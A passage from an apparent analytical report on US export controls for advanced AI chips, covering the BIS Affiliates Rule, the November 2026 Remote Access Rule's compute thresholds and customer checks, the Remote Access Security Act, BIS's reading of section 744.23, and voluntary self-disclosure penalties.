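| Company headquartered in Norway; two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 20%, Norwegians own the rest | Probably not covered | Covered |
| The same Norwegian company with listed stakes of 30% and 19% | Probably not covered | Not covered, but a red flag |

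The headquarters test would not affect the Singapore subsidiary's purchases of ordinary office computers. If BIS listed the parent and the Affiliates Rule were in force, the subsidiary would need a license for everything its parent needed one for, which could include those computers. The entries for Norway are marked "probably" because the 2023 rule did not specify when a large shareholder becomes an ultimate parent.

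While the suspension lasts, the Norwegian company probably falls outside both tests, even though listed parties own half its shares. Singapore differs because the Remote Access Rule generally requires a license to ship advanced chips there. The headquarters test still matters to the Shanghai developer if it sets up its next subsidiary in Norway.

### Where tracing fails

A nominee is a person or company that holds shares in its own name on behalf of someone else. If a customer's shareholder is a nominee, the seller may find the shareholder's correct name in the company register and still not know who the real owner is. Both tests depend on the real owner. Whatever the shareholdings, BIS also forbids a sale if the seller has reason to know that the customer is a front or shell for a listed party's unauthorized purchases, but a well-run front gives the seller no such reason.

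Addresses offer a weaker clue. Some Entity List entries are addresses rather than companies, and BIS connects them with providers of corporate secretarial services and with logistics firms involved in a lot of diversion. Under the Affiliates Rule, subsidiaries elsewhere are not restricted just because their unlisted parent has its registered office at one of these addresses. BIS reasoned that these subsidiaries may not present the same risk.

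A spin-off openly ends a parent company's ownership of a subsidiary. When Huawei sold Honor in 2020, the phone maker stopped being a subsidiary of a listed company. The Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Honor after the sale unless listed parties had bought at least half of it. Honor's headquarters are in Shenzhen, so the headquarters test would cover it, but only for advanced chips. A seller that checked Honor's owners only before Huawei sold it would afterward have had the wrong answer under the Affiliates Rule. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed has also changed owners. Because ownership can change between a chip order and its delivery, National Law Review recommends contracts that require customers to report a change of control and let the seller cancel shipments.

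A developer could also move its headquarters. If a group's top company moved from Beijing to Singapore, leaving no parent in China, the group would apparently fall outside the wording of the headquarters test, even if its founders, engineers and customers were all still in China. Without a definition of "headquartered", a seller cannot be sure whether a new registered office is enough or whether the managers must move too.

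### What company registers reveal

Sellers often start with the company register in the customer's country. In Singapore, anyone can buy a company's profile, which names its directors and registered shareholders. If a shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the seller has to continue the search there, where much less is public.

Many governments also keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. These registers exist mainly to help investigators fight money laundering, and chip sellers usually cannot use them. As of 2025, companies in Singapore had to tell the state registry about anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. The registry shared this information with public agencies but not with the public. Singapore had also begun to publish whether a shareholder was a nominee, but not whom the nominee represented.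 Malaysian companies reported owners with 20 percent or more, also mainly for the authorities. Hong Kong companies kept the information themselves and had to show it to law enforcement officers on request. The United Kingdom was unusual in publishing its register free of charge.

Even full access would not settle every case under the Affiliates Rule. If only stakes above 25 percent must be reported, a register would show the 30 percent owner in the earlier example but could omit the 20 percent owner, whose stake brings the total to half. A seller without access has to rely on the customer's account or on commercial databases. BIS mentions "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some countries and treats them as a reason for sellers to check more carefully.

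### The cost of checking

Exporters' lawyers objected to the amount of work the rule required. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* called the duty to investigate ownership "eye-popping". Before the rule, a seller could compare a customer's name with the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined list of restricted parties. That list would not include most of the companies the Affiliates Rule restricts. Skadden's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* (2025) told exporters to check their customers, suppliers and distributors again, and warned that they might have to wind down some sales. ArentFox Schiff hoped that BIS would accept a public internet search from small exporters that could not afford a screening service.

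BIS answered that companies should already be doing this analysis for Treasury and commercial vendors could help. It expected the new Entity List provisions to generate about 170 extra license applications a year. That number is a poor measure of the cost, since a seller may have to investigate thousands of customers to find the few that need a license.

The comparison with Treasury also fits American companies better than foreign ones. Treasury's prohibitions apply mainly to Americans and to dealings within the United States, whereas the EAR also apply to American goods abroad. A Malaysian distributor that resells American servers may never have needed a sanctions program, so it would have to set up ownership checks from scratch.

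The Affiliates Rule would save BIS work because it would not need to list as many subsidiaries individually. But with each listing, BIS also disclosed in the Federal Register that a particular company belonged to a restricted group. Under the rule, the seller would identify that connection privately and keep the record in its own files, unless it applied for a license. BIS has said it may publish guidance on some of the companies the rule covers, but it has not promised a full list.

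## The November 2026 rule on remote access

A chip seller can correctly identify its customer's owners and still not know who will use the chips. An independent data center in Malaysia with no Chinese shareholders might rent all its servers to a developer in Beijing. The Remote Access Rule addresses such cases by requiring sellers to ask about the data center's customers as well as its owners.

The rule is 132 pages long. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license for chips going to foreign data centers that give covered companies more than a set amount of computing power. A separate provision requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories make on chip designers, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

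### When section 744.24 requires a license

A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that the data center receiving them lets, or will let, covered companies use more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply. The requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips, as well as related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, when companies ship it separately.

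The EAR often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts. The exemption does not apply if a company has reason to know the product will end up in a restricted data center. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that this applies "at any point in the chain" of development, production or use. A Taiwanese manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own servers.

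The license requirement depends on how the data center uses its total computing power. Under this wording, a seller would apparently need a license to send a single server to a data center already above the threshold, even if the server was for a Norwegian hospital.

Computing power that a covered company rents through an intermediary counts toward the threshold just as it would under a direct lease. The rule's preamble also includes access by a customer from an unrestricted country that is training AI models for a covered company, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". For example, a Singapore company with no Chinese owners might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a client in Beijing. A supplier who knew of the arrangement would need a license to ship chips to that data center, even though the client would never log in.

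The wording on providing models could apply very broadly, perhaps even to a developer that only sells a Chinese business access to a finished chatbot. It is also unclear how much of that developer's computing power would count toward the threshold. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's direct control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but supplying a model to a covered company can still affect who may ship chips to the data center that produced it.

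### The threshold in hardware

BIS gives the threshold only in TPP. National Law Review converts it into numbers of chips and servers, using approximate figures for each product:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
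| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (a rack of 72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (a rack of 72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a license. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" by comparison. But the limits measure different things, since the old one applied to a year's shipments to a customer, while the new one applies to the computing power that covered companies can use at a data center, regardless of when the chips arrived.

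In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to closely examine data centers of more than 10 megawatts. By a rough calculation, the 95 H100 servers in the table would draw about one megawatt. Sellers that based their checks on that guidance may therefore have to examine much smaller sites.

The threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A covered company could run 757 H100s continuously for a year, or 6.6 million GPU-hours, and stay below it.

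Several customers can also exceed it together. The rule refers to "companies", plural, and WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 400 H100s at the same data center, each would have about 6.3 million TPP, and the total would be about 12.7 million. The operator would have to add up their shares, because neither customer would necessarily know about the other.

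### One customer at two sites

Suppose a covered company rents 500 H100s at each of two foreign data centers:

- At each site: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP
- At both sites together: 1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP

Whether section 744.24 applies depends on whether these are "linked data centers". According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another law firm alert, data centers are linked if their networking infrastructure lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The connection can be digital, so the buildings don't need a dedicated cable between them.

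If the sites are linked, their total is about a third above the threshold, and a supplier that knows the facts needs a license to ship advanced chips to either one. If they are not linked, each is below the threshold and could rent up to 257 more H100s to the same customer without exceeding it, provided it had no other covered customers.

A supplier may find the difference hard to see. An operator would know whether it had pooled its own sites, but if the two sites belonged to different operators, the tenant's engineers might divide a training run between them without telling either one. It is unclear whether the tenant's own software would count as linking the sites, since the definition concerns the data centers' networking infrastructure. Each operator could truthfully report 500 H100s to its supplier, and neither supplier would have reason to add the two figures.

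Unlinked sites can still need licenses for other reasons. If they were in Malaysia, the supplier would generally need a license to send the chips there. If the tenant used more than half of either site's computing power, BIS's interpretation of an older control would require a license regardless of the total.

### What the seller has to find out

The license requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, so a seller can defend itself by showing that it did not know. Under Note 3 to the new section, a seller that wants to show this must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about a data center's customer checks, including the center's questions about ownership and control.

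The data center's customers therefore first tell the operator who they are and who owns them. Greenberg Traurig says the operator should also identify the technologies, end uses and access arrangements involved. The operator passes information about its checks to the supplier, but BIS does not automatically receive a copy. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer and a distributor before reaching a data center, and the license requirement applies to each company that exports, reexports or transfers them with the relevant knowledge.

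Note 3 refers to information about the data center's checks, which may not include a list of its tenants. One operator might send its supplier a description of its screening procedure and a statement that no customer is covered. Another might send each customer's name, owners and number of rented chips. BIS could use the second reply to test whether the data center was below the threshold, but would have to ask more questions if it received the first. The meaning of "sufficient" will probably depend on how BIS treats the first sellers it investigates.

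If a data center refuses or is unable to answer, this raises a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a restricted use, unless the seller resolves it before going ahead. Some summaries mention the red flag but not the presumption. This understates the seller's risk, because without the presumption BIS would have to show by some other means that the seller was aware of the restricted use. An operator that has promised its tenants confidentiality would be "unable" to answer, so the promise would not protect its supplier.

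The presumption is less useful to BIS when the data center gives a complete but false answer. The seller would then have plausible records on file, and BIS would need other evidence that the seller knew the answer was false. The rule makes it riskier for sellers to avoid asking questions, but they still depend largely on the honesty of the operator and its customers.

### Ownership questions and the license requirement

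Under Note 3, sellers have to ask whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control a data center's customers. The license requirement is narrower. It depends only on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a customer can have Chinese owners without being a covered company.

For example, a cloud company might have its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, with a Shanghai investor holding 20 percent of its shares. The data center's checks should identify the investor, but that stake alone does not make the cloud company a covered company, and its use of 1,000 H100s would not by itself require a license. A license would be required if it were renting the chips on behalf of a covered company.

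The rule is less clear when an individual owns the customer. If one person living in Beijing owned all of the Singapore company, Note 3 would plainly require the data center to identify that person. But a person has no headquarters and is not obviously an "ultimate parent company", so on a literal reading the rule might not cover the customer.

Not all law firms keep the two tests separate. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering access by companies "owned or controlled by" people or companies in the restricted countries. A data center that followed this description might turn away customers whom section 744.24 allows it to serve. Holland & Knight ties the license requirement to headquarters, but thinks "ultimate parent" in Note 3 appears broad enough to include control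 as well as ownership. If BIS takes that view, some companies with Chinese minority shareholders could be covered after all.

According to the preamble, BIS asks the broader questions to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Information about control could show that a business that formally left a Chinese group still takes instructions from it. A seller that learns this has more to investigate, even if the new company's registered headquarters are in Singapore.

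### Changes after delivery

A data center's customers can change after its chips arrive. A supplier that ships chips without a license must now tell the recipient that using them later for restricted access will require a license. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on know-your-customer checks. According to Jones Day, the notice must also explain that whoever uses the chips for restricted access must get the license. The recipient would then have difficulty claiming that it didn't know about the rule.

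If an operator in Norway bought 1,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leased them all to a Chinese developer, the operator would need the license, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) therefore describes section 744.24 as a control on operators of foreign data centers. The section also applies to their suppliers, and it can apply to a company that holds the chips but took no part in importing them.

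The original supplier might hear about the new tenant only if the operator ordered more chips. National Law Review suggests that suppliers consider whether their procedures would detect changes of use after delivery. A supplier could put a duty to report new tenants into its sales contract, but it might have trouble enforcing that duty against an operator that needed nothing more from it.

Data centers that already served covered companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to deal with their existing contracts. A&O Shearman describes this period both as the time within which operators must obtain a license and as an "application window". Under the first reading, an operator that applies in early February might have to cut off a tenant if its license hasn't arrived by the deadline. Lawyers generally say that operators must get the license within the 90 days,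 so applying early is safer.

BIS applies this transitional requirement to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think it probably refers to the threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of new chips.

WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. If a tenant has used the same chips in the same way since 2025, BIS has no recent change of use to treat as a transfer. BIS may believe that continuing the service is itself a violation, or it may be relying on the operator's need for more American hardware.

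### Reports to BIS

The rule creates several filings. The table leaves out sellers' customer records and their notices to recipients, because neither routinely goes to BIS.

| Filing | Who files it | When | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application under section 744.24 | The company shipping the chips, or the operator changing their use | Before the shipment or change of use | That a data center serves or plans to serve covered companies above the threshold |
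| License application for an existing service | An operator already serving covered companies | In time to get the license by February 17, 2027 | That such a service exists and the operator wants to continue it |
| License application for the five countries | The company shipping the chips | Before the shipment | Details of a proposed shipment, whatever the use |
| Monthly report under section 743.10 | A supplier shipping to a US-headquartered recipient in the five countries without a license | By the first business day of the next month | The companies, products and quantities involved |
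| Recommender-system report | A company relying on the exception for such systems | As a condition of using the exception | The arrangement for which the company claims the exception |

BIS could learn the most about remote access from existing operators' applications, since these concern tenancies that began when neither side expected to report them. But an application to keep serving a Chinese tenant might reveal that the operator broke the older control, which gives operators a reason to hold back. BIS advises companies that broke that control to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

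The monthly reports are more detailed but concern hardware. According to National Law Review and Greenberg Traurig, the supplier must name every party to the transaction and its role in each report, and identify the ultimate parents of the recipient and end user. The supplier also gives the destination, any additional end users, each product's classification, name, stock number, TPP and quantity, and the date of each shipment. Suppliers have almost no time to collect all this for a shipment made on the last day of a month.

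BIS could use these reports to calculate how much computing power an American cloud company had received in Johor during a given month, but the reports may not show who rented it. The supplier must report end users other than the recipient, but at the time of shipment it may not know about customers who will start renting the following year. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centers run by American companies abroad. An American operator in Malaysia could therefore receive chips under the monthly reporting system and still need a license before renting too many of them to ByteDance.

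The exception for recommender systems matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose video platforms depend on such systems. It covers computing power that a data center provides only for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content to users. A system that also generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Anyone who relies on the exception must report to BIS online.

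The same chips can run either kind of system. A covered company might rent 2,000 H100s to rank videos, then start training a chatbot on them at night, and the exception would no longer apply. The purchase records would not show the change. To check the original report, BIS would need the operator's logs, and perhaps information about the tenant's software that the operator does not have.

The law firms' accounts mention no plan to publish these filings. License applications stay confidential unless Congress or the Commerce Department releases them. The public is more likely to learn about remote access from the published versions of companies' comments on the rule.

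BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license for particular items, customers or destinations because of the risk of a restricted use. The company's competitors may not know about that risk. A listed company might have to announce the notice if it affected enough of the company's business, as Nvidia did over its H20 chip.

### Shipments to the five countries

BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will be diverted. It reviews applications for these countries case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

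If chips were already on their way when BIS published the rule, shippers have 30 days, until December 19, 2026, to deliver them under the old requirements.

The governments of these countries face pressure too. BIS said it would watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion, and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower export-control status. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. The threat of these measures gives governments a reason to collect more information about their data centers, but the rule does not require them to send any to BIS.

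BIS treats the United Arab Emirates separately. In July 2026 it approved the country's government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the destinations with a new license requirement, with an exception for those approved parties. A&O Shearman links the country's treatment to the July rule and says BIS will presume approval of applications. Section 744.24 applies worldwide, so an approved Emirati operator would presumably still need a license to give covered companies computing power above the threshold.

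### Checks on chip designers

A Chinese company could also get computing power by designing its own chip and having a foreign factory make it. BIS presumes that certain chips made with the most advanced processes are restricted data center chips, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The Remote Access Rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is located in the five countries or in certain other countries of concern, including China, or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorized status under BIS's rules.

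If the designer has neither status, the factory now needs a license to ship chips presumed to be for data centers to any destination. A factory in Taiwan must therefore find out where its customer is and where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. National Law Review recommends checking the two separately, since a design company in Germany may belong to a group in China.

The change affects some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

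### Gaps in the rule

The rule does not apply to chips inside the United States. If a covered company rents those chips, neither the chip supplier nor the cloud company has to make the new checks or apply for a license under section 744.24.

Covered companies can also rent smaller amounts abroad. Ten unlinked data centers could each provide 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer without any of them reaching the threshold. The developer would have access to 7,000 chips, or about 111 million TPP. It could not easily use all the chips for one large training run without pooling the sites, but it could run finished models for users or carry out many smaller experiments. BIS would not learn of the total from any filing under section 744.24.

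The rule does not define "remote access" either, as WilmerHale points out. In ordinary use, the term covers a developer that rents a server and runs its own code. It less clearly covers a company that never logs in but pays a data center to carry out a training run and deliver the result. The preamble refers to training models "for" a covered company, which suggests that BIS would count this as remote access, but a definition in the regulation itself would be clearer.

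### Responses and next steps

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the announcement as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Companies with questions about the rule's undefined terms will have to ask BIS, even though it did not write the rule.

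Alibaba's warning about its data center plans and Asian lenders' hesitation over loans are more about losing customers and computing power than about the work of reporting. Law firms have focused on the new checks, which Holland & Knight expects to be a significant burden for chip designers, exporters, data center operators and cloud providers. The firm warns companies to prepare for enforcement inquiries. WilmerHale questions whether BIS had the legal authority to issue every part of the rule.

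BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The comment period lasts 60 days. Greenberg Traurig gives the deadline as January 18, 2027, and National Law Review gives January 19, apparently because the 60th day is a federal holiday. BIS can amend the rule after reading the comments, but the deadline for existing operators comes only about four weeks after the comment period closes.

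On December 5, 2026, the announcement of the rule was still the newest item on BIS's news page, so the page listed no amendment. Any licenses BIS had granted might not appear there, because BIS does not normally announce individual licensing decisions.

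## The dispute over legal authority and past dealings

The Remote Access Rule mostly concerns chips that companies ship, or put to a new use, after November 19, 2026. But BIS states in the same document that some rentals going back to 2023 already needed a license, although it had told the industry for years that renting out computing power was not an export. Operators who relied on that advice now have to decide whether to report themselves.

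### The advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company that asks how the EAR apply to its business. In its main opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the EAR do not cover the service. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, and it was not the exporter of the data their computations produced.

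The opinion had limits. Sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer could still be an export. Americans also needed a license to provide any service, including cloud computing, that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

Another of the five answers helps BIS today. Some computers left the United States under a license exception that barred nationals of Iran, Cuba and a few other countries from using them, even remotely. BIS wrote that this bar still applied if a cloud provider owned the computers, although the provider's service was outside the EAR. BIS exempted systems that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. That reason does not apply when a developer leases a whole cluster, because the operator knows which servers it has set aside.

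So even in 2009, BIS thought that exported hardware could come with limits on who used it remotely. But those limits were written into the license exception, where an exporter could read them before shipping. The 2023 chip rules contained no express limit on remote users.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to foreign customers who used software on an American server without downloading it. Because it concerned software rather than rented chips, it is useful to a data center operator mainly as evidence that BIS still held its earlier view. BIS's online list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included both letters in May 2026.

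BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company had told BIS that providers could not see what their customers were running. An operator that built a cluster for one Chinese AI developer was in a different position and could not be certain that the opinion protected it. The industry relied on the opinion anyway, and Wise (2026) writes in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* that cloud companies had based their compliance work on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

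### Hardware or service

BIS now argues that it regulates the chips, not the service. On this view, an operator that starts renting exported chips to a covered company puts controlled hardware to a new use, which counts as an in-country transfer and can require a license.

The argument is strongest when a seller ships chips to a data center that it knows will serve covered companies. That shipment is an ordinary export, and BIS has long required licenses based on what a buyer plans to do. The argument is weaker when the chips are already installed, because their owner and location stay the same and only the customer renting them changes. If BIS can call that change a transfer, it can control much of what the 2009 opinion described as a service.

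WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule more mildly, as narrowing the old position considerably without overturning it. A cloud company that rents out ordinary servers can presumably still rely on the 2009 opinion.

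### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's support for new legislation complicates its case. According to WilmerHale, the agency had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to control cloud access.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Its definition of remote access has several parts:

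- a foreign person uses an item under US export jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent";
- the Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

Under the bill, BIS would have to write regulations before any rental was banned, and could then penalize both the foreign user and the company providing access. Negligence could be enough for a civil penalty, but the bill would not change the standard of proof for crimes. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the US economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

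The definition does not require the hardware to be abroad. A developer in Beijing that rented chips in Virginia would appear to meet it, whereas the Remote Access Rule does not cover chips inside the United States. The bill is also not limited to AI chips.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under existing laws and regulations "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record. Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said the bill would let the Commerce Department require a license when, for example, a Chinese firm rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. Ten months later, BIS announced that it already required a license for some rentals of this kind.

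These remarks do not settle the question, because members of Congress speaking in 2026 cannot determine what an earlier Congress meant in 2018, and an agency may want clearer or wider powers even if it believes it already has some. Since the bill would cover data centers in the United States, BIS had a reason to support it either way. Still, a company accused of breaking the rules in 2024 could fairly ask how it should have known about a control that the bill's sponsor thought did not exist.

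The House passed the bill 369 to 22, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists another 39 members as not voting. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A Senate version by two Republicans and two Democrats has been before the same committee since December 17, 2025. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. Passage would strengthen BIS's position on future rentals, but the text does not make earlier ones unlawful.

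### BIS's reading of section 744.23

BIS relies on section 744.23 of the EAR for those earlier rentals. The October 2023 version required a license to send advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted place. BIS now interprets "for" to include chips in a data center whose only or main remote user is a covered company. WilmerHale quotes BIS as putting the main user's share at "greater than 50 percent of total compute". Under that interpretation, the supplier or operator may have needed a license even if the covered company never owned a chip.

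The reading makes sense for some deals. If an operator signs a Chinese tenant, borrows against the lease and then orders servers to fulfill it, the chips are "for" the tenant in the ordinary sense. BIS also said in 2023 that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers to get around the controls.

The 50 percent test is much harder to find in the 2023 wording. An operator could not have worked out from the word "for" that a tenant with 51 percent of a site needed a license and one with 49 percent did not. National Law Review notes that the rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power to China as a service, and calls BIS's approach "regulatory prestidigitation."

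Other statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at the time support the same reading. In the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public what "additional regulations" it might need for cloud customers who develop powerful AI models. Covington told clients in *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that the rule "does not impose restrictions" on companies that rent out computing infrastructure. BIS's question was about cloud customers in general, so it does not prove that the agency considered every foreign rental lawful, but a reader could easily conclude that any restrictions on cloud rentals were still to come. In its December 2023 FAQs, BIS answered five questions about section 744.23, none about rented chips.

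The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had the same understanding. Its cost estimate for the bill, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, contrasts BIS's power over exports with remote access, for which the agency "is not authorized" under its current regulations to require licenses or impose penalties. This statement concerns the regulations rather than the underlying statute, so it bears directly on section 744.23. CBO used information from BIS for its staffing figures but does not attribute the legal point to the agency.

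Even lawyers writing after the November rule describe the earlier law as incomplete. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the old rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through other countries' data centers, and Jones Day also describes a gap. BIS calls section 744.24 both a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls". Both descriptions can be true because the sections measure different things, but neither would have given anyone warning in 2024.

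BIS has a reasonable case against an operator that bought a cluster for one Chinese tenant, but a weak one against an operator that bought chips for general use and later found that a single customer had taken just over half of them.

The reading also doesn't specify what total the share is measured against. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) says the test depends on who is the exclusive or primary user of "the item", and that this may raise questions about bare-metal rentals, in which a customer gets a whole physical server to itself. If BIS looked at each server separately, a Chinese customer renting one bare-metal server in a site of 1,000 would be the exclusive user of that server. WilmerHale's quotation refers to "total compute", which suggests that BIS looks at the data center as a whole. It is also unclear whether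 idle chips count toward the total.

One section depends on a share and the other on an amount, so a rental can fall under one, both or neither. The table uses H100s and assumes one covered customer at an unlinked site outside the five countries.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the covered company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
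| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | License | No license |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 19.0 million | License | License |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 31.7 million | No license | License |
| 5,000 | 700 | 14% | 11.1 million | No license | No license |

### How voluntary self-disclosure works

BIS advises companies that breach section 744.23 to make a voluntary self-disclosure. The company first notifies the Office of Export Enforcement, BIS's investigators, and then reviews its own records. For a serious matter, it normally has 180 days to submit a full account of what happened, who took part, and the items involved and their value, with supporting documents and a signed statement that the account is true. Minor or technical violations need only a short account.

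The investigators can close the case, send a warning letter, negotiate a penalty or refer it to the Justice Department for prosecution. A company gets credit only if its disclosure arrives before the government has learned substantially the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry.

BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule in effect since September 16, 2024, revised this procedure and the penalty guidelines. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Final Rule for Voluntary Self-Disclosure Procedures* (2024) explains that it also changed how BIS calculates the base penalty, which is the starting point for a settlement. The base depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers the case egregious. The legal maximum is usually twice the value of the transaction. For a transaction worth $20 million, the upper limits of the base penalty would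 be:

| Type of case | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $10 million (half the value) | $20 million (the full value) |
| Egregious | $20 million (half the legal maximum) | $40 million (the legal maximum) |

BIS then adjusts the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors. Recent cases fit this pattern fairly well. The German company Bosch disclosed that two subsidiaries had sold sensor products and software to Huawei without authorization, and BIS fined it about $36 million, half the value of the exports. Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) adds that the Justice Department decided not to prosecute. Bosch had gone to the department before finishing its internal investigation. Companies that fear prosecution have to disclose to the Justice Department as well as BIS,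 because the department's policy rewards only disclosures made to its own offices.

Disclosure does not guarantee leniency. Exyte, another German company, reported that its Chinese affiliate had caused distributors to deliver 884 low-sensitivity items, worth $2.85 million, to a listed chipmaker. It still paid a $1.5 million penalty, out of a possible $5.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026).

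A company's own legal theory may not protect it either. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, sent machines to South Korea for further assembly and then to China, relying on an argument borrowed from customs law. BIS rejected the argument and collected a penalty of about $252 million, which Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports as the agency's second-highest ever. An operator that rented out chips in 2024 has a better defense because its legal theory came from BIS itself.

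### Why silence can count against a company

Self-disclosure is voluntary, and a company that stayed silent used to risk little more than losing a penalty reduction. In April 2023 BIS announced in a memorandum that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports that the September 2024 rule incorporated this memorandum and two others into the EAR. A company that finds a serious problem and decides not to disclose it can now face a larger penalty than one that never detected the problem.

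This could discourage companies from reviewing their past leases, because an operator that has never reviewed its 2024 leases has not clearly made a deliberate choice. That is harder to argue now that BIS has published its reading of section 744.23 and law firms have sent it to their clients. BIS would still need evidence of a deliberate choice, such as an email or board minutes.

### An operator with a 60 percent tenant

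Suppose an independent operator in Norway bought 1,000 H100s in early 2024 and soon leased 600 of them to a company headquartered in Beijing. The operator's lawyers had read the 2009 opinion and saw no need for a license, and the lease is still in effect.

The rental amounts to 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold in section 744.24. The transitional period for existing services probably doesn't apply either, if "significant volume" means the same threshold. Under BIS's reading of section 744.23, however, the operator may have been in violation since 2024. A larger operator with a 40 percent tenant might have to apply for a license by February but would have no past violation to disclose.

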